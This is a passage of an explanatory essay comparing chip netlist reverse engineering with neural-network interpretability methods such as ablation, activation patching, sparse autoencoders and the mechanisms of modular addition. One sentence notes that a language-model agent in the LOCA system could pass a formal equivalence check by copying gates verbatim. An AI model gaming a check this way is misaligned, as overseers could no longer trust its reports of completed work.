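A blog post, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), objects that the result is overstated because chips separate hardware from software. The games are programs in memory, so no transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong. The objection is fair, and it is stronger for networks than for brains. In Olah's table, the processor corresponds to a network's architecture and the program to its parameters. Jonas and Kording damaged the processor and left the program alone, whereas ablating a neuron removes part of what the network learned in training.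 A neuron could therefore serve a single behaviour. But networks can also share parts between behaviours, as the toy network in the first section does with neuron 2, and an ablation can then mislead in the same way as the broken carry.

Interpretability researchers can intervene on a network exactly and as often as they like, as Jonas and Kording could with their simulated lesions. They can also freely choose the input and the value that replaces the original. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a first step that shows whether a component is necessary. Activation patching goes further by copying a component's activation from one run into another.

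A few patching trials on the adder show what the carry wire contributes, which the three games couldn't. The carry worth 4 is 1 in 6 + 3 and 0 in 4 + 3. If a researcher copies the carry from the first sum into the second, the answer to 4 + 3 changes from 7 to 11. The same copy adds 4 to any other sum in which the carry was 0, unless the result overflows.

Researchers need to choose the replacement value with some care, because setting an activation to 0 may put the network in a state that never occurs normally. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a technique that replaces the component's activation with a constant, starting from its average and adjusting it until the network performs as well as it can. The remaining loss in performance is a better measure of the information the component was supplying. Hu and colleagues caution that patching results also vary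 with how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output.

Even a well-chosen intervention can mislead when the rest of the system reacts to it. After researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Redundancy causes similar trouble. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it on both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Only the double intervention revealed that each side could restore the other. Jonas and Kording's lesions tested none of the 6502's roughly 6.2 million pairs of transistors.

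Hu and colleagues use these cases to separate causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from causal role. To establish a part's role, a researcher has to propose what operation it performs and predict which quantities an intervention will change and which it won't. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) write in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that many interpretability studies locate a neuron or neural circuit that affects a behaviour but don't specify its operation. They give the example of factual recall in language models. Researchers had located layers that carry a fact, but this didn't reliably tell them where to edit the model to change the fact.

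In response to Jonas and Kording, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) proposed a test of understanding based on intervention in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*. Someone who claims to have reverse engineered a system must provide a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes that would produce it. The limit on length rules out storing a simulation of the whole system, so the 6502 simulator wouldn't pass, even though it reproduces the chip's behaviour. For the 4-bit adder, the desired behaviour might be to compare two words bit by bit and output 1 wherever they differ. Someone who understands the adder can see that holding the three carries at 0 would do this, but a list of the games that each carry breaks wouldn't show it. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no general procedure can meet their standard for every system,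 but they also work through small systems for which it can be met.

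## Recovering words and arithmetic units from chip designs

Jonas and Kording grouped the 6502's transistors by their wiring, but they didn't search the chip for known parts such as adders. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that automates that search for chips in general. The tool identifies the adders, multiplexers, counters, memories and other standard parts in a flattened netlist, and the gates that make up each one. The analyst needs only the netlist and the chip's datasheet, which describes the chip's general purpose and pins.

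A netlist contains too many groups of gates to test each one against a library of known parts. A full adder built from NAND gates is one group of nine, and a netlist of 1,000 gates contains more than 10²¹ groups of that size. Subramanyan and colleagues therefore use quick tests to propose likely groups, then check what those groups compute. Several of their methods come from *WordRev* (2013), a word-finding tool by Li, Gascón and colleagues, a team that largely overlaps with Subramanyan's.

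### Finding the bitslices

A bitslice is a small Boolean function with one output that is repeated once per bit to build a word-level operation. The carry of a full adder, ab + bc + ca, is a typical example. To find bitslices, the tool works out each gate's output as a function of wires a few steps back. These wires form a cut, which is a set of wires in the gate's fan-in cone whose values together determine its output.

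The nine-gate full adder in the first section shows how this works. Its outgoing carry, n34, comes from these gates:

```
n34 = NAND(n41, n52)
n41 = NAND(n12, n30)
n52 = NAND(n15, n63)
```

The remaining wire, n15, is the XOR of n12 and n30, built from four NAND gates.

Every gate has one trivial cut, which contains only its own output. To get the others, the tool takes one cut from each of the gate's inputs and merges them, discarding any result with more than six wires. Here n41 has the cuts {n41} and {n12, n30}, and those of n52 include {n52}, {n15, n63} and {n12, n30, n63}. Merging them gives n34 several cuts, including these four:

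| Cut of n34 | n34 as a function of the cut |
|---|---|
| n41, n52 | NAND(n41, n52) |
| n41, n15, n63 | (NOT n41) OR (n15 AND n63) |
| n12, n30, n52 | (n12 AND n30) OR (NOT n52) |
| n12, n30, n63 | (n12 AND n30) OR (n30 AND n63) OR (n63 AND n12) |

All four rows describe the same gate, but only the last one is the carry formula. The tool has to try many cuts because there is no way to tell in advance how far back to look.

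It then compares each function with a library of bitslices. The order of the inputs is arbitrary, so the comparison treats ab + c and bc + a as the same function. It also ignores how the gates are arranged, so a full adder made of XOR, AND and OR gates matches the same library entry as one made of NAND gates.

In the designs that Subramanyan and colleagues tested, gates averaged between 15 and 35 cuts of up to six wires. Allowing more wires would have increased the number of cuts significantly. They don't consider the limit a serious restriction, since most common bitslices have fewer than six inputs. But the method relies on gates having few inputs. A neuron that takes input from 1,000 others will usually have no cut of six or fewer wires except the trivial one, so cut enumeration can't be applied unchanged to a trained network.

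### From bitslices to a 4-bit adder

The tool next joins bitslices that compute the same function if they are linked by a shared signal or a propagated signal. For example, a one-bit multiplexer computes sa + (NOT s)b, so it outputs a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. Eight of these that share the same s probably form an 8-bit multiplexer. A signal is propagated when the output of one bitslice is an input of the next, as in a carry chain.

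Suppose the 31-gate version of the 4-bit adder is somewhere among thousands of unlabelled gates. Matching produces a long list of functions from all over the netlist, and seven of the entries belong to the adder:

| Wire | Cut | Function |
|---|---|---|
| n03 | n22, n57, n34 | XOR of three |
| n14 | n66, n49, n91 | XOR of three |
| n34 | n12, n30, n63 | Carry |
| n40 | n05, n71 | XOR of two |
| n63 | n05, n71 | AND |
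| n88 | n12, n30, n63 | XOR of three |
| n91 | n22, n57, n34 | Carry |

The two carries form a chain because n34 is in the cut of n91. The chain continues back to n63, which is a plain AND. A full adder's carry reduces to an AND when there is no carry-in, so n63 belongs to the lowest column.

The sums can then be placed by their cuts. Wire n40 has the same cut as n63, n88 the same as n34, and n03 the same as n91. The last XOR, n14, takes n91 as an input but has no matching carry, because synthesis deleted the carry out of the top column. The output word is therefore n40, n88, n03, n14, from lowest bit to highest.

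A rule that joins only identical functions would have linked just n34 and n91, because synthesis simplified the columns at both ends. To recover the whole adder, a tool needs extra rules for the end columns or must compare larger pieces of the netlist with a reference adder.

Dividing the inputs into words is harder. The columns give four pairs of wires: n05 and n71, n12 and n30, n22 and n57, and n66 and n49. Swapping the two bits within a column never changes the sum, so the analyst can't tell from the adder which wire of each pair belongs to a and which to b. This leaves eight ways to split the pairs into two words. To choose between them, the analyst has to look outside the adder, for example at the registers that feed it.

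The chain rule may fail completely on an adder with a lookahead carry unit. The unit can compute several carries directly from the input bits, and then the earlier carry wires aren't in the fan-in cones of the later ones, so there is no chain to follow.

The largest of the eight main test designs was a floating-point unit with 14,291 gates. The final results for this design included 59 decoders and 140 multiplexers found through shared signals, and 37 adders or subtractors and 10 parity trees found through propagated signals. A decoder turns a binary number into a signal on one of several wires, and a parity tree checks whether an odd number of bits are 1.

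### Following a word through the gates

Each recovered unit suggests some words, because wires that go through the same operation side by side probably belong together. The tool then tries to follow these words through the surrounding logic. For instance, if a known word passes unchanged through a multiplexer, the wires on the other side also form a word.

The tool uses symbolic simulation because a 32-bit word has more than 4 billion possible values, too many to simulate one at a time. Each wire can be 0, 1, D, not-D or X. D stands for a bit that could be either 0 or 1, not-D is its opposite, and X means the value is unknown. The usual gate rules extend to these values. For example, D AND 1 is D, while D AND 0 and X AND 0 are both 0 because an AND gate with a 0 input always outputs 0.

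Consider a block of logic that selects between two words, u and v, and inverts the result. A control wire c makes the selection, and each output bit is

w = NOR(u AND NOT c, v AND c)

To test whether u reaches the output, the tool sets every bit of u to D and every bit of v to X. With c at 0, the first AND gives D and the second gives 0, so w is not-D. With c at 1, the first AND gives 0 and the second gives X, so w is X. If every bit behaves this way, the tool identifies w as a word that equals the inverse of u whenever c is 0. The result holds for any v, because the bits of v were unknown.

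In a real netlist, the tool must first find wires that might form the new word and wires that might control it. It takes the gates that the known word feeds and groups their outputs into proposed words by gate type and by the input port that the known word enters. The candidate control wires are those that can affect every wire in a proposed word through a few gates. The tool tries these three at a time, in all eight combinations of 0 and 1. Ten control wires give 120 sets of three, or 960 simulations per proposed word. The tool accepts the proposed word if some simulation gives D or not-D on every wire, and can then follow that word further. It can also work backwards from a word to the wires that supply it.

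This step can multiply the number of known words. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, an earlier paper by Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, used a simpler version that followed words across structurally identical gates. Starting from 758 words in the floating-point unit, propagation found 2,461 more. WordRev's symbolic version proved more effective.

### Matching whole modules

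The tool can also cut the netlist at known words. If it has two input words and an output word, it can treat all the logic between them as a candidate module and compare it with a library of reference modules, such as adders, subtractors and shifters. This avoids the six-wire limit and also works for logic without a regular pattern of connections.

A candidate usually has other inputs besides the two words. These side inputs often select an operation, so the candidate may match an adder under one setting and a subtractor under another. Let X be all the bits of the input words, Y the side inputs, C the candidate and R the reference. The tool tests whether

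∃Y ∀X: C(X, Y) = R(X)

The tool checks whether some setting of the side inputs makes the candidate and the reference agree on every possible input. To do this, it connects the outputs of the two modules to a comparator and passes the resulting formula to a solver for quantified Boolean formulas, which are logical formulas containing "there exists" and "for all".

A simple adder-subtractor has one side input, s. It XORs every bit of b with s and uses s as the carry into the lowest column. When s is 0, b is unchanged and the module computes a + b. When s is 1, the module inverts b and adds 1, so it computes a - b. The solver finds s = 0 when the reference is an adder and s = 1 when it is a subtractor.

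The order of the two quantifiers matters. If "for all X" came first, the side inputs could be set differently for each value of X. A module that just copied its side inputs to its output would then match every reference in the library, because some setting would always give the right answer.

Subramanyan and colleagues used this method to find the 8-bit arithmetic unit of the oc8051, an open-source version of a common microcontroller. The unit adds, subtracts, rotates and negates, and the setting of its side inputs selects the operation. Joining bitslices couldn't have found the unit, because each bit's function depends on that setting. Arithmetic units differ in their operations, the width of their inputs and the number of bits that select an operation, so the researchers had to take the operations and widths from the microcontroller's instruction set.

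Other parts of the tool look for components, such as counters, that have a characteristic pattern of connections and then verify how they behave. When a binary counter goes up by 1, a bit flips only if all the lower bits are 1. Each flip-flop must therefore feed itself and all the higher ones. The tool looks for sets of flip-flops connected this way and uses a SAT solver to check that they follow the flipping rule and share conditions for counting and resetting. It found five counters in the oc8051.

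### Choosing among overlapping modules

These methods run independently, so the modules they find often share gates. A memory contains many multiplexers, for example, so the memory search and the bitslice search will both find them. For the oc8051, the tool produced 9,392 modules, more than the design's 8,164 gates.

In their earlier paper, Subramanyan and colleagues removed modules that were completely contained in others and left the remaining conflicts to the analyst. In the later one, they choose among the modules with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each module i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the module is in the final list and 0 if it isn't. If Sᵢ is the number of gates and storage elements in module i, the problem is to

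maximise S₁x₁ + S₂x₂ + S₃x₃ + …

under the condition that, for each element, the variables of the modules containing it add up to at most 1. No element can then belong to two modules in the list. Alternatively, the analyst can set a target for the number of elements covered and minimise the number of modules.

This version has to accept or reject each module as a whole, which can leave gates uncovered. For example, a 5-bit multiplexer might have 16 gates: three for each bit and one inverter that all the bits share. If two of its bits are also part of a 60-gate memory, choosing the memory rules out the whole multiplexer, so the final list covers 60 gates. Subramanyan and colleagues solve this by giving each bit of a multiplexer its own variable. The list can then contain the memory, the other three bits and the inverter, which together have 70 gates. On the test designs, this change raised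 coverage by 0.5 to 11.8 percentage points.

For the oc8051, the final list had 350 modules instead of 9,392, while the share of gates covered fell only from 79% to 76%. Most of the discarded modules were decoders, whose number dropped from 5,447 to 48.

The researchers chose to let each element belong to at most one module, which makes the output easier to read. In a network like Red Hat's, where neurons have several roles, an integer program with this rule would have to leave out some of those roles or merge everything that shares neurons into one large module.

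### How much the tool explained

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the tool on eight designs. The table shows the results after they resolved the overlaps.

| Design | Gates | Modules in final list | Gates covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS16, a 16-bit processor | 6,986 | 49 | 93% |
| oc8051, a microcontroller | 8,164 | 350 | 76% |
| RISC FPU, a floating-point unit | 14,291 | 497 | 73% |
| ae18, a microcontroller | 3,466 | 171 | 65% |
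| Router for on-chip messages | 896 | 98 | 64% |
| Open8, a small processor | 1,807 | 118 | 62% |
| cpu8080, a processor | 2,258 | 181 | 61% |
| eVoter, a voting machine | 1,360 | 78 | 45% |

That comes to about 74% of all the gates in the eight designs. No design took much longer than three minutes.

The three largest designs did best because they have a large datapath, the part of a chip that stores words and operates on them, and datapaths are full of repeated bitslices. In the smaller designs, a larger share of the gates is control logic, which controls what the datapath does in each clock cycle. Control logic tends to differ from bit to bit, so there are no repeated bitslices to match. Subramanyan and colleagues didn't design the tool to recover control logic and never expected to reach 100%.

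The tool also failed to fully recover some regular logic. In circuits that test whether one number is less than another, it could find the repeated bitslices but couldn't join them, because their connections didn't follow a clean pattern. For registers and memories, it could usually tell which bits belonged together but not their order. It sometimes recovered the order by following an ordered word from an adder to the register.

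A gate counts toward these percentages even if the module it belongs to reveals little. More than half of the eVoter's 78 modules are gating functions, which combine a word with one control signal. The tool checks what a module computes, so its labels are normally correct, but the analyst still has to find out what the module is for. The percentages also don't measure how closely the recovered words match those in the source code. *Leveraging FPGA Primitives to Improve Word Reconstruction during Netlist Reverse Engineering*, by McKendrick, Simpson and colleagues, similarly criticizes WordRev for being tested on several designs without any measure of accuracy.

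They also point out that a netlist may not determine a single correct grouping. A processor's designer could store each instruction in one register or use separate registers for the operation and its arguments, and both versions of the source can produce the same netlist. So even a perfect algorithm can't always recover the designer's words, and a tool can lose points for an equally sensible grouping.

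#### A chip with 375,090 elements

Subramanyan and colleagues also analysed a much larger design, a highly optimised system-on-chip with 375,090 combinational elements (gates and similar parts without memory). They call it BigSoC to keep its identity confidential. Many of its elements were buffers, delays or pairs of inverters that cancel out, presumably added for electrical reasons. Removing these and some duplicates left 168,730 elements.

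The searches for counters and shift registers were still too slow to run on the whole chip, so Subramanyan and colleagues divided it into the seven cores listed in the datasheet. Each core had its own reset input. They marked every storage element with the reset inputs that could affect it, then collected the gates in the fan-in cones of each marked group. Only 176 gates ended up in more than one core, and about 5% ended up in none, probably because they connect the cores to each other.

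The tool covered between 62% and 88% of the gates in each core, and 68% of the whole simplified chip. The 88% was for the video core, where more than 12,000 of the 19,422 gates belong to a single structure that reads the screen's memory. The researchers wrote a special algorithm to detect that structure after learning from the datasheet that the chip had a video controller. The structure contains about 7% of the simplified chip's gates, so part of the 68% came from this special algorithm rather than general methods.

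#### Finding a planted Trojan

An analyst may not need full coverage to find something suspicious. To test this, Subramanyan and colleagues added a hardware Trojan to the oc8051 that forces the arithmetic unit's results to zero after five XOR instructions in a row. The Trojan added only 25 gates and 11 storage elements. In the modified design, the tool found an additional counter and a gating function that could set the arithmetic unit's output to zero. Decoders connected the counter to the gating function.

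An analyst who noticed that a counter could disable the arithmetic unit would have good reason to be suspicious, even without knowing what it counted. In the eVoter, the researchers planted a Trojan that redirects votes to a chosen candidate after a secret sequence of seven key presses, and the tool found the multiplexer that replaces the voter's choice. The researchers argue that an analyst would probably have caught both Trojans, but they already knew where to look and didn't test this on analysts who hadn't seen the original designs.

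### Later ways of finding words

Many word-finding methods assume that all bits of a word have similar logic around them, but synthesis often breaks this pattern. For example, if a 4-bit register resets to 0001, the lowest bit needs logic that sets it to 1 and the other three need logic that sets them to 0. The same reset signal still affects all four. Tashjian and Davoodi (2015), in *On using control signals for word-level identification in a gate-level netlist*, use such control signals, which design tools insert in large numbers, to identify words. Nothing in the netlist marks a wire as a control signal, so their procedure looks for bits whose surrounding logic is partly alike and uses this to find a small set of relevant control signals. They report that it identified many words with high accuracy on benchmarks where the words were already known.

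Arithmetic is easier to find on FPGAs because it often leaves chains of carry elements in the netlist, as it did in the iPhone chip. In *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, Narayanan, Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues detect word-level operations from these chains and combine this with earlier methods adapted to lookup tables. Their tools assigned between 34% and 100% of the gates in a set of real designs to a known operation or a known module with memory. This range is even wider than for Subramanyan and colleagues' eight designs, but the results aren't directly comparable because the designs and the basic elements differ.

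McKendrick and colleagues use the same idea to improve the starting point for register recovery. On the FPGAs they studied, one carry element handles four bits. If its four outputs go straight to four flip-flops, those flip-flops almost certainly hold part of one word. If there is other logic in between, the tool doesn't group them at this stage. Memory blocks and multipliers provide similar clues. In *Reverse Engineering RTL Models from DSP Slices in FPGA Netlists*, Kota, Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues recover the operations performed by the FPGA's ready-made arithmetic blocks. They analyse the control signals that select each block's operation and the connections between blocks.

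ReBERT learns what makes bits similar instead of using a rule written by hand. It uses BERT, a language model that represents each item in a sequence according to its context. According to WISCAD's *Best Paper Candidate* (2024), a summary by the Wisconsin research group behind the tool, ReBERT turns the gates into a sequence of tokens. A plain sequence would lose the branching structure of the logic, so the tool also encodes each gate's position in a tree. Karadağ and colleagues place such models among the methods that group bits by comparing the logic around them. A learned comparison may tolerate changes that would defeat a fixed rule, but a high similarity score, unlike a bitslice match, doesn't prove anything about what the gates compute.

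Progress since 2013 is hard to judge because researchers test their tools on different designs and often don't publish the tools. WordRev was never released. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of papers with available tools or data and succeeded for only seven of the 187 papers in their survey. They also criticise tests on netlists that contain only arithmetic, because a method that works on those may give false matches or become too slow on a complete chip.

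More recent work combines language models with formal checks. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) introduces LOCA, which divides a netlist into fan-in cones and assigns them to language-model agents working in parallel. Each agent rewrites its cone as readable source code. A formal tool either proves that the new code is equivalent to the gates or returns an input on which they differ. An agent could pass this check by copying the gates into the source code, so LOCA also measures how much shorter the new description is.

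## Recovering features and addition from trained networks

The chip tools in the previous section find a word by grouping wires. The closest thing to a word in a neural network is a feature, but because of superposition, grouping neurons won't find it.

A feature is also harder to define, and Olah considers several definitions. A feature could be a property that people can name, such as "contains a car", but that leaves out anything people don't understand. It could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats counts as much as cars alone. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation divides into, or as the properties that a network would ideally represent with one neuron each if it had enough neurons.

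Some features need more than one direction. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites earlier work which found that language models place the days of the week on a circle. A circle takes two dimensions and puts Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday, which a straight line from Monday to Sunday can't do. This kind of feature is a little more like a hardware word, because one axis of the circle means about as little by itself as one wire of a 32-bit number.

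### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It takes a list of activations x and computes a list of values f(x), called latents, most of which are 0. Each latent has its own direction. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its latent and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The directions make up the dictionary. The researcher chooses its size in advance, and it normally has more directions than the original layer has neurons.

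*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the general form of the quantity that training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty for using too many latents, often the sum of their absolute values. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. If it is too high, the autoencoder leaves out real features, and if it is too low, so many latents are active at once that they are hard to interpret.

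The first section described a layer whose two neurons represent cats, tax and rain as three directions 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder with three latents could learn those directions, which would give each latent a clear label even though neither neuron has one. A text that mentions only cats would then set one latent to 1 and the other two to 0, and the reconstruction would be exact.

### Where sparse autoencoders go wrong

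The penalty is only a stand-in for interpretability, and training can reduce it in unhelpful ways. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Suppose the network represents these two properties as perpendicular directions of length 1. When the word is "short", both latents should be 1, so the penalty is 2λ if it equals λ times the sum of the latents. But if the second latent's direction instead points halfway between the two, that latent alone can rebuild the same activations with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The first latent is then active for words that start with S, except "short".

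This is called feature absorption. If other latents take over three of ten S-words in this way, the absorption score is 30%. Someone who trusted the label "starts with S" would be wrong about those three words and could not detect the mistake from the reconstruction error.

Latents can also be too narrow or too broad. A feature for punctuation may split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which latents merge independent features. For example, one latent for "red triangle" may replace separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

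A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features are right. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 fits to artificial data with known features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the fits recovered the full set of features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports a related problem in language models. A few activations in some models are so large that up to 99.9% of all the variation lies along one direction. An autoencoder that captures this direction can therefore explain nearly all the variance while missing much of the variation in other directions. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

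The dominant direction also makes the features unstable. It can be built from sparse parts in more than one way, so each training run uses a different set of latents for it. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that two runs had in common rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

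A bitslice search gives the same answer every time it runs on the same netlist. It is unclear whether a sparse autoencoder should do so, even in principle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes among its open questions when the data determine only one dictionary, ignoring the order and scale of its directions. It also warns against reading too much into a failed search, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size, penalty or data.

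### Grouping features into larger units

Even a good dictionary leaves the researcher with far too many parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model is a transformer, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each token.

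Lindsey and colleagues first trained a substitute for the MLP layers that computes with sparse features instead of neurons. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute and the original. They then drew an attribution graph, in which nodes are active features and connections show how strongly one feature affects another. After removing the weak nodes and connections, they grouped features with related meanings into supernodes by hand.

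One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the simplified graph, a "Dallas" supernode activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues checked this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to Sacramento.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before measuring the effects of such changes, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. But the groups still depend on a person's judgement about which features mean the same thing, and the researchers call their simplified graphs subjective. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

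Parts are easier to group automatically when they share something measurable, as the bits of a register share control signals. In networks that add, neurons share a frequency.

### How a small transformer adds

Hardware tools routinely find adders, so addition is a good test of how well the comparison with neural networks holds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

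The algorithm is easiest to see on a clock face. The hours are 30 degrees apart, so adding 10 and 3 means adding angles of 300 and 90 degrees. The sum, 390 degrees, is the same angle as 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

A network can't add angles directly if it stores each number as a point on the circle. It has only the point's coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. For a number a and a frequency k, these are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The coordinates of the sum follow from the angle-sum identities:

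cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 10 + 3 on the clock, the coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 3 are (0, 1). The identities give (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. On a circle of 113 points, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the correct answer. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the closest wrong answers are 8 too high or 8 too low, but at frequency 35 they are almost on the opposite side of the circle from the correct answer. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores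 5 and these wrong answers score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the weights. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for nearly all of the weights between the MLP neurons and the scores. Along the corresponding directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

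This is strong evidence for what the MLP layer computes, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that it doesn't explain how the neurons compute it. The figures are also approximate, whereas an equivalence check on a hardware adder gives a yes-or-no answer. A comparable result for a network requires a separate kind of proof.

### The pizza algorithm

The angle-sum identities require the network to multiply two inputs, which attention can do but a plain MLP layer can't do easily. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. They concluded that the first uses the method above, which they call the Clock, and that the second uses a method nobody had described before.

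They call the new method the Pizza because it works inside the circle. The network averages the two points, which gives the midpoint between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor is a direction that depends only on the sum. The first is a number that depends on how far apart a and b are, and it can be negative, in which case the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. On a clock face, with 12 counted as 0, it works out like this:

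| a, b | Sum modulo 12 | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10, 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 9, 4 | 1 | 195° | 0.26 |
| 1, 7 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 2, 8 | 10 | None | 0 |

The first three pairs have the same sum, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either 15 or 195 degrees gives the position of 1. The network therefore only needs to know which line the midpoint is on, and it can ignore the side by taking an absolute value, which is easy for neurons that replace negative totals with 0. The score for an answer c becomes

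|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The last two rows show the weakness of this method. When two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the network can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Several circles with different frequencies help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right. With three circles, it got 91.4% and the Clock network got 100%.

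For single circles from the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once.

### One algorithm or two?

Two later papers by largely the same group dispute that these are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and clustered the neurons automatically. For each neuron, they tabulated the input it receives for all 59 × 59 pairs and used a Fourier transform to find the strongest frequency in the table. Neurons with the same strongest frequency formed a cluster.

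In both networks, two dimensions described more than 99% of the variation within the cluster they examined, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Zhong and colleagues had relied partly on the networks' final scores, which depended on the distance between a and b much more in one network than in the other.

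*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes all the known solutions as versions of one strategy. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one in every set. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks fit this well.

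Hardware has a similar ambiguity, since adders with and without a lookahead unit match the same reference adder in an equivalence check. Whether the Clock and the Pizza should count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. A more abstract description covers more networks but gives an analyst less to search for in the weights.

### Addition in language models

Most language models can add two-digit numbers without being trained specifically to do so. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that these models also represent numbers with waves of different frequencies. According to the paper, MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers work out properties such as whether it is even.

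Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line, which gives the number's size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position of 36 on the first three circles shows that it is even, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, and ends in 6. Its position on the fourth shows where it falls between 0 and 99. The line needs one coordinate and each circle needs two, so the helix has nine dimensions.

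Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by patching it in. They ran a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activations with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, the score recovered by 7.21 with the helix and by 8.34 with the actual activations. It recovered by 6.13 with a nine-dimensional summary of the activations, even though the summary wasn't restricted to any particular shape.

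Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models then rotate the helices, as in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer. The combining step is the least certain, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the computation that performs it.

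#### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths. An approximate path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit, but does so exactly. Its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

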